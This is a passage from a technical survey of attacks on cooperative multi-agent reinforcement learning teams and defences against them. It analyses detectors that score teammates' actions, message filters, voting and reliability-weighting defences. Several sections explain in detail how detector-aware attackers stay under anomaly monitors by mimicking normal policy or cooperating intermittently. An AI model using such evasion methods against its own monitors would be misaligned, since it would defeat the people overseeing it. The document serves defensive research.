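The robot that lured a teammate away had to drive off in view of the others, so a watchful team might have caught it. Xue and colleagues left implicit communication out of their study because, they write, the attacker's behaviour there is "often bizarre, making the attack trivial and easily detectable". They make this claim in a single sentence in the description of their experiments and cite nothing to support it. They tested neither an attack through actions nor a detector that monitors actions.

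The claim depends on three premises: an attacker can do harm only by acting unusually, the honest agents can see what the attacker does, and they know normal behaviour well enough to notice the difference. Any of these can fail at the junction. Car 1 might mislead car 2 by stopping only slightly more often than an honest car would. A lorry might hide car 1 from view. Honest cars might brake so erratically that no braking looks out of place.

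Behaviour that looks bizarre to a person can also go undetected by the system under attack. Any spectator would have noticed Gleave and colleagues' contorted blocker, but the runner had no detector. The claim that attacks through actions are easy to detect therefore has to be tested against actual detectors.

### Scoring a teammate's actions

Lischke, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an early detector for compromised agents. It combines a network trained on examples of attacks with networks that predict each agent's next actions. They report detection of up to 100% when the attacker interfered often. But the detector needs the states and actions of all the agents, which no single agent with a partial view would have.

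Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents watch one another instead. The detector works as follows:

1. Once the team has finished learning, each agent trains a neural network for every teammate. The network predicts the probability of each action the teammate might take next, using only what the watching agent has observed.
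2. At every step, the watching agent compares the action its teammate took with the action it considered likeliest.
3. It averages these comparisons into a normality score, either over the whole episode or over a window of recent steps.
4. It raises the alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

With p for the predicted probabilities and aₗ for the action at step l, the score after t steps is

cₜ = (1/t) × Σ log( p(aₗ) / p(likeliest action) )

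Each term is zero if the teammate takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. Dividing by the probability of the most likely action accounts for the watcher's uncertainty. An action with a probability of 0.2 is suspicious if another action had a probability of 0.7, but not if it was one of five equally likely actions.

Suppose car 2 predicts at every step that car 1 will keep its speed with probability 0.7, brake gently with probability 0.2 and brake hard with probability 0.1. For an honest car 1, the score averages

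0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) ≈ −0.45

The same calculation for other ways of driving gives:

| Car 1's behaviour | Keeps speed | Brakes gently | Brakes hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 20% | 10% | −0.45 |
| Always brakes hard | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.95 |
| Brakes hard slightly too often | 60% | 20% | 20% | −0.64 |
| Never brakes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

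A car that always brakes hard can be detected quickly because an honest car has only a one in a thousand chance of braking hard three times in a row. A mild shift in braking is much harder to detect because an honest car's average also varies by chance.

A car that never brakes gets the best possible score, although it would drive on even with a pedestrian in the street. Car 2 would infer that the street is clear, which could be deadly. The 2023 detector reacts only to low scores, so it would miss this behaviour unless car 2 had other evidence that car 1 ought to be braking.

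### How well detectors catch the most damaging attacks

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated tasks. Two were *StarCraft II* battles with teams of five and ten units, one was a chase in which three agents hunt a prey, and in the last, five agents collect food on an 8×8 grid. They compared an attacker that controlled one agent's actions and had learned to minimise the team's reward with an attacker that tampered with one agent's observations. An attack counted as detected if any honest teammate raised the alarm. The AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was:

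| Task | Attacker controls actions | Attacker alters observations |
|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II*, five units | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| *StarCraft II*, ten units | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Chase | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

These results support Xue and colleagues. In the larger battle, which can last 150 steps, teammates detected both attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. In the chase, which lasts 25 steps, detection took a larger share of the episode. Units in *StarCraft II* have more than ten possible actions, and the predictor assigns some of them very low probabilities, so an attacker that picks one stands out. Agents in the chase have only five actions, which are almost equally likely in the first few steps, so every action scores close to zero during those steps, whether or not an attacker controls the agent.

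The 2023 detector assigns a probability to each item on a list of actions, but a real car can brake with any force. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to such continuous actions. The watching agent now predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For an action a that consists of one number, the score for a single step becomes

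z = −½ × ((a − μ) / σ)²

If the bell curve is accurate, an honest agent's score then averages −½ in every situation. For an action made up of d numbers, the average is −d/2 and the variance is d/2. In the four test tasks, the measured averages were within about 2% of −d/2.

A constant average allows the detector to add up small deviations over time. It keeps two running totals, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high:

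low total ← max(0, low total + (m − z)/s − w)

high total ← max(0, high total + (z − m)/s − w)

Here m and s are the expected average and standard deviation of the score, and w is an allowance for ordinary variation. Either total can trigger the alarm. This is the CUSUM procedure, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect when a process drifts.

Suppose car 2 expects car 1 to brake at 3 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and car 1 keeps braking at 4. Each step scores −2. With w = 0.5, the low total grows by about 1.6 per step and passes a threshold of 5 on the fourth step. If car 1 always brakes at exactly 3, each step scores 0 and the high total passes 5 after 25 steps. Real driving varies, so braking that never varies is also suspicious. The new detector can therefore catch an attacker that the old one would rate as more normal than an honest agent.

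The new detector had an AUC between 0.993 and 0.999 against the most damaging attack in all four tasks, and it usually detected the attack in fewer than five steps. The older detector, applied to the same tasks by dividing each range of actions into intervals, had an AUC between 0.758 and 0.972. Kazari and colleagues also tested the new detector with two compromised agents in two of the tasks, where its AUC was at least 0.997 against the strongest attack.

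A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker interferes in one episode out of 1,000, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of honest episodes. It would raise about ten false alarms for each real attack. Operators would have to investigate all of these alarms or accept more missed attacks to reduce the false ones.

In these tests, only honest agents could raise an alarm. In practice, a compromised agent might also accuse an honest teammate. Kazari and colleagues mention a rule that instead requires several agents to agree. This would stop a lone false accuser but be slower or less sensitive when few agents have a good view.

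### What the watchers have to see and predict

The 2025 detector works only if the watching agent knows the sequence of actions its teammate has taken. The agent can infer these actions without observing them directly, as when a car works out from another car's successive positions whether the other car braked. But every agent needs at least one teammate that can follow its actions, which Kazari and colleagues call a prerequisite for distributed detection.

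They also tested a method that looks for anything unusual in an agent's own observations instead of monitoring its teammates' actions. Its AUC against the strongest attack was 0.61 in one task and 0.55 in another, hardly better than chance. The attack did severe damage in both tasks, so observing the consequences of hostile actions was not enough to detect them.

Detection depends just as much on the quality of the prediction. An agent's action may consist of several numbers that normally go together, such as the forces on its joints. When Kazari and colleagues simplified the predictor to treat these numbers as independent, its AUC against random actions in the chase fell from 0.84 to 0.53, because each number was plausible on its own and only the combination was wrong.

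The allowance w must also suit the task. In Multiwalker, where five two-legged robots carry a package, the AUC for detecting random actions was 0.99 with w = 0.5 but 0.55 with w = 1. An operator would have to choose w before knowing which attack to expect.

### Doing damage without looking strange

An attacker that aims only to cause damage has no reason to behave normally, so a detector that catches it may still miss one that is trying to hide. Kazari and colleagues therefore also stress-tested the detector by training attackers with knowledge of it to give up some damage in order to look normal.

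In the 2023 paper, an attack is "expectedly undetectable" if its average score never falls below any honest teammate's threshold. Finding the most damaging such attack is intractable, so Kazari and colleagues require the score to stay high only on average over time. Every attack that meets the strict condition also meets this relaxed one, so the damage from the worst attack under the relaxed condition is an upper limit on the damage an expectedly undetectable attack can do. In practice, a learning algorithm has to search for that worst attack, and the limit is reliable only if the search succeeds.

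In both *StarCraft II* battles and the chase, attacks that were harder to detect did less damage. An attacker could hide by keeping the compromised agent close to its normal policy, but the team then did better at its task. One would expect this trade-off if Xue and colleagues were right.

The exception was foraging, where a detector-aware attack did as much damage as the unrestricted one, and the honest agents detected it in only about 20% of attacked episodes. The unrestricted attack was easy to detect in the same task, with an AUC of 0.979. Its strange behaviour must have been unnecessary for causing the damage, since the detector-aware attack did as much without it.

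Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one to predict another's actions. The task may also require such precise cooperation that a small change could ruin it. For example, if two agents are needed to pick up food, an agent that regularly arrives a step late could greatly reduce the team's performance while barely departing from its usual route.

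Both conditions are also likely to occur outside the test. Agents often work together because they can see different things, and many teams have to coordinate closely. Car 2 relies on car 1 because the van blocks its view, so car 2 also can't easily judge whether car 1 had a reason to brake.

*Balancing detectability and performance* deals with the same trade-off for a single agent whose actions an attacker can alter. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) measures stealth with quantities from information theory, which describe how much evidence an attack leaves behind. A standard quantity of this kind is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the car that brakes hard slightly too often, it is

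0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.046

per step. An observer who knew exactly how the honest and the compromised cars behave, and thought both equally likely at first, would need about 100 steps to reach odds of 100 to 1 that car 1 was compromised. If car 1 always brakes hard, two steps are enough. The harm doesn't have to shrink in the same proportion, because a single badly timed stop can cause an accident.

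The paper's attacks reduced performance and were hard to detect in tests on managing an inventory and controlling a simple linear system. The paper concludes that researchers should look for ways to make attacks easier to detect.

### The attacks that escaped in 2025

Kazari and colleagues' results don't fully support the conclusion they draw from their later tests, that only attacks with a very limited impact can even partially escape detection. For each attack other than the strongest, the table below gives the damage (the fall in average team return) as a share of the strongest attack's damage, followed by the new detector's AUC.

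| Attack | Multiwalker | Chase | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100%, 0.996 | 100%, 0.993 | 100%, 0.995 | 100%, 0.999 |
| Detector-aware, less cautious | 89%, 0.929 | 99%, 0.988 | 90%, 0.992 | 91%, 0.907 |
| Detector-aware, more cautious | 81%, 0.954 | 88%, 0.968 | 69%, 0.912 | 61%, 0.876 |
| Random actions | 66%, 0.995 | 91%, 0.843 | 66%, 0.677 | 18%, 0.997 |
| Small changes to normal actions | 32%, 0.674 | 31%, 0.653 | 27%, 0.884 | 9%, 0.581 |

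In World Comm, a team chases an opponent that can hide in forests. Random actions by one member lowered the team's return by 19%, from 37.6 to 30.4. Kazari and colleagues call this reduction negligible, but it is about two thirds of the loss from the strongest attack. Detection had an AUC of 0.677, which means that an attacked episode looks more abnormal than an honest one only about two times in three.

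Random actions did even more damage in the chase, 91% as much as the strongest attack, with a detection AUC of 0.843. In Multiwalker, small changes to normal actions did about a third of the maximum damage and were hard to detect. Pistonball, in which ten pistons move a ball, fits the conclusion better because the attack with the lowest AUC did only 9% of the maximum damage.

Random actions in the chase also did slightly more damage than the more cautious detector-aware attack and were harder to detect, even though the detector-aware attacker had trained for 20,000 episodes to balance damage against avoiding detection. The trained attacks therefore can't show the most damage an attacker could do undetected.

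The older detector was better at detecting random actions in both tasks, with an AUC of 0.893 in the chase and 0.713 in World Comm. But its AUC against the strongest attack in World Comm was only 0.821. A team that chose its detector by performance against the strongest attack would have picked the newer one, which missed more random behaviour.

Other researchers have since tested the 2023 detector, with less encouraging results. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its F1 scores in eight tasks. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against the attack by Li and colleagues, which controls one agent directly, and between 0.36 and 0.71 against the paper's own attack, which misleads agents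 by altering what they observe.

F1 depends on the alarm threshold and on how common attacks are in the test, so these scores aren't comparable with an AUC, but they can be used to compare attacks. In a *StarCraft II* battle where the team had 27 soldiers, Li and colleagues' attack reduced the team's win rate from 94% to 39%, with an F1 of 0.65. The new attack reduced the win rate to 28%, with an F1 of 0.36. Because the new attack did more damage and was also harder to detect, a trade-off between damage and detectability that holds within one family of attacks may not hold between families.

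### When nobody sees what an agent did

In the settings discussed so far, the honest agents could observe their teammates' actions. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which they can't. A central controller plans an action for every agent, but some agents are Byzantine and may do something else after seeing the plan. The controller doesn't know which agents these are, and it observes only its own plan, the state and the reward. A detector that scored the planned actions would be useless, because it would only be checking the controller's own instructions.

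The controller can still try to learn a plan that works well whatever the Byzantine agents do. Sun and Wang call the return that a policy π guarantees against the worst possible interference its security value, W(π), and the best achievable security value v*. If the controller uses policy πₖ in episode k and can expect a return of mₖ under the interference that actually takes place, its shortfall in security is

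v* − W(πₖ) = (v* − mₖ) + (mₖ − W(πₖ))

The left side, summed over K episodes, is the security regret. The first bracket sums to the return regret, which measures how the team has done in practice. The second sums to the response gap, D, which measures how much worse the attacker could have made things. The controller's records contain information about the return regret but possibly none about D.

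Sun and Wang prove this with two worlds that look identical. Their example is abstract, but it translates easily to cars. In each episode, an honest car 1 chooses the left or the right lane, and a compromised car 2 either holds back or swerves. In world L, the left lane is safe from a swerve and the right lane isn't. In world R, it is the other way round. The team earns 1 point unless there is a crash:

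| Car 1's lane | Car 2 | Reward in world L | Reward in world R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Holds back | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Holds back | 1 | 1 |
| Left | Swerves | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Swerves | 0 | 1 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that car 2 always holds back. The team earns 1 point in every episode in both worlds, so its return regret is zero and the records are identical.
2. Since the records are identical, any learning algorithm must choose the left lane with the same probability p in both worlds.
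3. If car 2 can swerve at any time, this policy guarantees p points in world L and 1 − p in world R. The best policy guarantees 1 point in either world, by always taking the safe lane.
4. The shortfalls are therefore 1 − p in world L and p in world R, which add up to 1 in every episode and to K over K episodes.
5. In at least one of the worlds, the expected security regret is K/2 or more.

After 1,000 episodes without a crash, the controller could still be at least 500 points short of the best guarantee. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, nor would a better algorithm or knowing from the start that car 2 was compromised.

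Showing the controller what car 2 did wouldn't help in this example either, since car 2 holds back in both worlds. The attacker hasn't yet done the harmful thing, so nobody has learned which lane is safe. If the actions are hidden, the controller also can't tell whether car 2 is following the plan. Xue and colleagues observe that malicious agents can avoid detection by pretending to cooperate some of the time. They were writing about messages, but the same applies to actions.

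The theorem is about what an algorithm can guarantee in every possible case. It doesn't imply that every team with hidden actions is insecure, or that nobody can ever learn from an attack. Sun and Wang also give an algorithm whose expected security regret is at most of the order

H² S √(AK) + E[D]

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and E[D] the expected response gap. The earlier method on which they build had S√S in place of S. If the attacker always does its worst, D is zero and the average shortfall per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it. A consistently vicious attacker teaches the controller how to defend itself. One that holds back keeps D large, and the team stays vulnerable.

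The bound is far from a practical guarantee. With the constants in Sun and Wang's theorem, it exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first five million episodes, even in a game as small as the one with two lanes. The algorithm also requires the controller to solve a difficult planning problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang don't show that this can be done in a reasonable time.

Their paper also shows why a safe team may have to be unpredictable. Suppose the team earns a point only if an honest agent and a compromised one make different choices between 0 and 1, and the compromised agent must choose without seeing the plan. If the honest agent always chooses 0, the attacker can match it and the team earns nothing. If the honest agent chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the team earns half a point on average whatever the attacker does. But then each choice has a normality score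 of zero, so the 2023 detector would not notice if an attacker took over the honest agent.

### Whether messages are harder to police

Xue and colleagues' argument depends on messages being less conspicuous than actions, and they say that restricting an attack to messages makes anomalies difficult to detect. But the attacked messages they plotted were quite different from the originals. Their defence also begins with a network that picks out suspicious messages, and the defence worked poorly when they replaced this network with a random choice of agent. The network must therefore have recognised false messages better than chance, although it had learned from examples labelled as true or false.

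Attacks on messages can be subtler. Tu and colleagues ruined object detection with small changes to messages. Small changes to continuous actions were also hard to detect in the 2025 tests, but they did at most about a third of the strongest attack's damage. The tasks and the measures of damage differ too much to conclude that attacks on messages are harder to detect. That conclusion would require a test in which both kinds of attack did equal damage to the same team and faced equally well-trained detectors, and none of these papers includes one.

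Messages are easier to monitor than actions in one respect. A receiver gets them as exact numbers that it can store and compare, but it may have to infer a teammate's actions from a partial view. A receiver could also predict each message and score it as it would an action. But a message is useful because it contains something the receiver doesn't already know, and the receiver can't fully predict or check that part. The same is true of informative actions. If car 2 could predict exactly when car 1 would brake, it would learn nothing from the braking.

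Hostile messages are also easier to stop in time. A filter can examine a message before anyone acts on it, but a hostile action has already changed the environment by the time a teammate observes it. Sun and Wang point out that screening can't undo that damage. Even a detector that needs only a few steps may be too slow if the first hostile action causes a crash.

Xue and colleagues' attacker leaves the compromised agent's action policy unchanged, so a monitor that scores only actions can't detect that agent, however strange its messages are. The monitor might wrongly flag an honest agent that believed those messages and then did something unusual. The same could happen to car 2 if it slowed down for a false stop.

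## Defences for messages and defences for actions

Before car 2 acts on a suspicious radio message, it can discard the message, repair it, give it less weight or compare it with other cars' messages. It can do none of this when car 1 brakes, because car 1 has already slowed down. Defences against hostile actions therefore have to prepare the honest agents for bad teammates or remove the agent responsible afterwards.

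### Authenticating the sender

With a digital signature, the sender uses a private key to compute a code from each message, and receivers check the code with a matching public key. If an interceptor changes the message, the check fails and the receiver can drop the message. A counter inside each message lets receivers detect old messages that someone resends. Encryption, by contrast, hides the content from eavesdroppers.

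An interceptor could still block signed messages, and signatures don't stop an attacker who controls the sender and therefore its key. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, note that encryption has the same weakness, because an attacker may hack an agent and change its messages before it sends them.

Authentication still limits what a compromised sender can do. An attacker who controls one car can send messages only as that car, instead of posing as five, so the honest cars can outvote it. If car 1 sends a signed "clear" to car 2 and a signed "pedestrian" to car 3, the two receivers can also compare messages and prove that car 1 contradicted itself. Comparing messages doesn't help if car 1 sends everyone the same false "clear".

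### Detecting and repairing false messages

Xue and colleagues defend their teams with a message filter that sits between the senders and the receivers. It works in three steps:

1. A detector gives each outgoing message a probability of needing repair, and the filter uses these probabilities to draw the messages it will treat as suspicious.
2. A reconstructor takes each suspicious message and estimates the original.
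3. The communication protocol combines the repaired messages with the others and delivers the result.

The attacker's policy stays fixed while the filter trains. The detector learns from the team's return under attack and from labels that mark the false messages. The reconstructor learns to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original message. It also trains on honest messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm. This training requires the original and altered versions of each message, which a simulator can supply.

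On the easy version of Traffic Junction, the filter raised the success rate under attack from 87.2% to 96.4%, compared with 99.9% without an attack. On the hard version, it raised the rate from 88.8% to 93.2%, compared with 94.9%. The filter recovered nearly three quarters of the loss on both versions, but the result on the hard version has a margin of 8.1 points either way. CommNet's return in the hunting game rose back towards its normal level, and NDQ's win rates in two *StarCraft II* battles rose back to around 60% and 55%. The filter still worked with two compromised agents, but it took much longer to train.

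The reconstructor works only from the altered message, so it can recover the original only if the attack leaves some trace of it. Xue and colleagues' attacker adds a perturbation to the honest message, which may well leave such a trace, but a compromised sender could overwrite the message completely. If car 1 sends the same "clear" whether or not it sees a pedestrian, no reconstructor can recover the warning. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, consider repair impractical because a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't already know.

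### Training against attackers that adapt

The filter had learned to stop one attacker. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train again, CommNet's return fell by about 30% in the version of the hunting game without a penalty for failed attempts and by about 20% in the version with one. The original attack had reduced the return by 40% and 33% respectively, but it stopped at a preset level, so the difference doesn't show how much of the worst possible damage the filter prevents.

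They responded by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the team loses counts as the attacker's gain. The defender looks for the filter policy ζ that does best against the attack policy ξ that harms it most:

max over ζ of [ min over ξ of E(team return) ]

Their method, R-MACRL, builds up a collection of filters and a collection of attackers:

1. It plays every filter against every attacker and records the average returns in a table.
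2. It solves the table for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of random mixtures from which neither side gains by switching.
3. It trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to the collections and repeats the process until the new policies bring no improvement or the rounds run out.

A small invented table shows why a mixture can be safer than any single filter:

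| Team return | Attacker X | Attacker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 | 20 |
| Filter B | 24 | 36 |

An attacker who knows the filter can hold the team to 20 points if the team always uses filter A and to 24 if it always uses filter B. If the team uses A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, it averages 30 points against either attacker.

The measured gains were consistent but modest:

| Method and task | Single filter | R-MACRL |
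|---|---|---|
| CommNet, hunting without a penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| CommNet, hunting with a penalty | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| TarMAC, easy Traffic Junction | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| TarMAC, hard Traffic Junction | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| NDQ, first *StarCraft II* battle | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| NDQ, second *StarCraft II* battle | 16.33 | 17.70 |

For CommNet and NDQ, the improvement was between 2% and 11%. The 95% intervals don't overlap in any row, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. However, these averages don't show how much a newly trained attacker could still reduce the finished mixture's performance. In Go, attackers trained from scratch beat a program that had been through nine rounds of defensive training.

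Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, also train the team against many attackers, but they select attackers that behave differently from one another. A team of N agents has N(N − 1) channels, too many for a single attacker to learn to disrupt easily, so they use N cooperating adversaries, each altering one sender's messages. With ten agents and 16 numbers per message, each adversary chooses 144 numbers, whereas a single attacker would choose 1,440. The adversaries may alter every channel, but only by a limited amount, because Yuan and colleagues consider robustness against unlimited changes to all messages almost impossible. In tests that included *StarCraft II* and Traffic Junction, they report robustness comparable to or better than that of the other methods.

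### Outvoting false messages

Sun and colleagues limit how many messages an attacker can alter but not how much it can alter them. Their certified defence, the ablated message ensemble (AME), applies when fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false. It takes decisions by vote:

1. During training, with honest teammates, an agent that receives N − 1 messages picks k of them at random at every step. It learns to act on its own history and those k messages alone.
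2. After training, it runs this policy on every possible set of k messages. Each set produces one proposed action.
3. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, it takes the action with the most votes. If its actions consist of continuous numbers, it takes the median of the proposals for each number.

Let C be the number of false messages, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(N − 1, k) sets, C(N − 1 − C, k) contain only honest messages. The false messages can therefore influence at most

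u = C(N − 1, k) − C(N − 1 − C, k)

votes. The theorem for listed actions states that if the winning action has more than u votes, at least one entirely honest set of messages also led to it. The agent can check the vote count at every step, provided it has an upper limit for C.

For example, suppose car 2 receives messages from five other cars, one of them compromised, and uses k = 2. There are ten pairs, six of which are entirely honest, so u = 4 and the winner needs at least five votes. Suppose also that car 2 has learned to brake if either message in a pair reports a pedestrian:

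| Situation | Votes to brake | Votes to accelerate | Car 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest cars report a pedestrian; the compromised car reports none | 9 | 1 | Brake |
| The street is clear; the compromised car reports a pedestrian | 4 | 6 | Accelerate |
| One honest car reports a pedestrian; the compromised car reports none | 4 | 6 | Accelerate |

The theorem applies in all three cases, but in the third case, car 2 drives on towards a pedestrian. An honest pair did recommend accelerating, because neither car could see the pedestrian. The vote would be the same if all five senders were honest, so the defence causes this mistake even without an attack, by treating a lone true warning like a lone false one.

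Sun and colleagues extend the theorem from single actions to whole episodes. If the winning action has enough votes at every step, and entirely honest sets of messages outnumber the others, the return under attack is at least as high as the worst return the agent could get from random honest sets. That worst return may be low when only one sender has the vital information.

The guarantee for continuous actions requires that more than half of the sets be entirely honest:

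C(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ C(N − 1, k)

Each number in the chosen action then lies between values that honest sets proposed. If honest messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if some sets suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a value in between may be the worst choice. The corresponding bound on the return is

return under attack ≥ normal return − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

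where V_max is the largest possible return, and ε_R and ε_P measure how much the reward and the next state can differ between actions in the honest range. The normal return is that of the policy that uses k random messages. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_P = 0.01, the permitted loss is 109 points, more than the whole return. In long tasks the bound is useful only if the honest proposals are almost interchangeable.

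A smaller k protects against more false messages but bases each proposal on less information. With nine or ten agents and two false messages, k can be at most 2 under the condition for continuous actions. With ten agents, each decision then takes 36 runs of the policy. In larger teams, the agent can sample some of the sets and accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

Sun and colleagues tested AME on a food-gathering task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. In both, undefended agents sometimes did worse under a learned attack than agents that never communicated. Ordinary adversarial training, which alternates between improving the attacker and improving the target agent, didn't help. AME's reward with one or two false messages was similar to its reward without an attack. With three, which its guarantee doesn't cover, it still did better than the alternatives.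 The agents' actions don't affect one another in either task, so the tests isolate the effect of messages but leave out teams whose members can also inform or mislead one another through their actions.

### Judging messages by what the receiver knows

Yu and colleagues object that voting gives false and honest messages equal weight. In their active defence, the receiver uses its own observations and history to judge each message. It computes a preference for every action from what it knows itself, adds the preferences that each message suggests, and converts the total into probabilities:

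total preference = own preference + Σⱼ wⱼ × preference from message j

The weight wⱼ, between 0 and 1, comes from a network that estimates how reliable the message is. Yu and colleagues prove that raising the weight of a message always raises the probability of the action that the message favours most.

Suppose car 2's own preferences are 0 for braking and 1 for accelerating. A true warning adds 3 to braking, and a false "clear" adds 4 to accelerating. With full weight on both messages, the totals are 3 and 5, and car 2 brakes with a probability of 12%. If the false message gets a weight of 0.2, the totals become 3 and 1.8, and the probability of braking rises to 77%.

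The reliability network trains on about 300,000 examples of honest and altered messages. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action that the agent would most likely have chosen without an attack. An altered message that does no harm can therefore count as reliable, and an honest one that points to a worse action can count as unreliable.

Yu and colleagues compared active defence with AME, adversarial training and an undefended TarMAC team. They used three tasks with five agents each and four kinds of attack that were absent from the network's training. Active defence had the best overall results. Adversarial training made the team slightly worse when there was no attack, and AME made it much worse, because its majority vote suppresses information that only one agent has. All four attacks compute each false message separately, so the tests don't cover an attacker that learns over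 many episodes how to make the receiver rely on its messages.

The method works best when the receiver can check a claim. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent receives a message that the target is in a location it has already searched. Car 2 cannot check what is behind the van in this way, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that judging reliability is hard when a message is likely to carry unique information.

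### Spreading communication over more channels

Some teams are fragile because they rely on a few channels. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication in a team trained with T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to contact. Their defence, DMAC, trains an adversary to block the channels that matter most. The adversary is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for blocking fewer channels, so it can't succeed by blocking everything. The team then retrains with these channels blocked and has to find other ways to share information.

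In *StarCraft II*, this raised the use of the least-used channel from 8.2 to 15.2 and lowered that of the most-used channel from 47.3 to 42.5. Average use hardly changed. In a hunting task, it rose by 9%. Ma and colleagues also compared DMAC with AME and R-MACRL under a learned attack on messages:

| T2MAC team | *StarCraft II*, no attack | *StarCraft II*, attacked | Traffic Junction, no attack | Traffic Junction, attacked |
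|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.2% | 27.8% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 91.9% | 50.8% |
| R-MACRL | 80.9% | 33.2% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 70.4% |

DMAC recovered more than half of the loss and also slightly improved the team's performance when there was no attack. Training with missing messages evidently also prepared the agents for false ones. But the attack still lowered the DMAC team's performance by more than 23 percentage points in each task, and retraining can spread communication across the team only if several agents have useful information to send.

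AME did much worse here than in Sun and colleagues' tests, perhaps because T2MAC agents contact only selected teammates and so have fewer messages to vote on. Unlike Yu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found that AME did not reduce normal performance. These results suggest that voting reduces performance little when messages overlap but substantially when each contains different information.

### Limiting how much one agent can depend on another

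Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, propose a defence that can cover both messages and actions. They build on a measure of the power that agent j has over agent i, which is the difference between i's expected return when j behaves normally and when j does its worst for one step. For actions, this is

power = Q(j's normal action) − min Q(j's worst action)

and for messages, the worst message takes the place of the worst action. Training penalises an agent for getting into situations where others have a lot of power over it.

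Suppose car 2 can approach the junction fast, relying on car 1's warnings, or slowly enough to stop by itself. The fast approach earns 10 points if car 1 is honest and −40 after the worst message, so car 1's power, the difference between the two, is 50. The slow approach earns 7 and 5 in the same two cases, so the power is 2. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of power, the fast approach is worth 5 and the slow one 6.8. Car 2 therefore chooses the slow approach, which earns the team 3 points less whenever car 1 is honest.

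The penalty doesn't require car 2 to detect anything. If car 2 approaches slowly, it is also better prepared for a false stop. But the penalty works only if the task has an acceptable solution that depends less on other agents, and the designer has to decide how much normal performance to give up for that solution.

### Removing a compromised agent

Once a detector has flagged an agent's actions, the team can try to exclude that agent. If it is a car, honest agents can ignore its radio messages but must still respond to its movements while it is on the road. Even if an operator switches the car off, it may block a lane, and the team has lost a member. In a *StarCraft II* battle where only one scout can locate the enemy, removing the scout could do as much damage as the attack.

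False alarms make removal riskier. In the earlier example of a detector that raised ten false alarms for every real attack, only one in eleven flagged agents was compromised. Removing a flagged agent would then help the team only if keeping a compromised agent did more than ten times as much harm as losing an honest one.

The flagged agent may also be a casualty of the attack. If car 1 brakes slightly too often and car 2 reacts with violent stops, car 2 will look more abnormal. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, address this with a method that traces a failure back to its source. They first test how fragile each agent's current decision is. Let J(o) measure how weakly the agent commits to its preferred action given the observation o. After a small change η in the observation, they compute

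remainder = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J(o) · η ]

which is the part of the change in J that a straight-line estimate misses. A remainder far outside its normal range means that small changes in what the agent observes can alter its behaviour abruptly. The first agent to reach this state becomes the provisional source.

The method then works backwards from the provisional source. It uses the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, to calculate how strongly each teammate's actions affected that agent and whether small deviations grew. If a teammate strongly amplified the deviations, it becomes the new candidate and the search repeats. Shefin and colleagues report that the method identified the true source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the setting, across 500 episodes of a navigation task and 100 of *StarCraft II*. At the lowest rate, an operator who removed the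 identified agent would remove the wrong one about one time in eight. The method also assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, and it diagnoses failures after they have happened.

### Training with bad teammates

A team can instead learn to cope while the compromised agent is still active. In adversarial training for actions, an attacker controls a teammate during training, and the honest agents learn to limit the damage.

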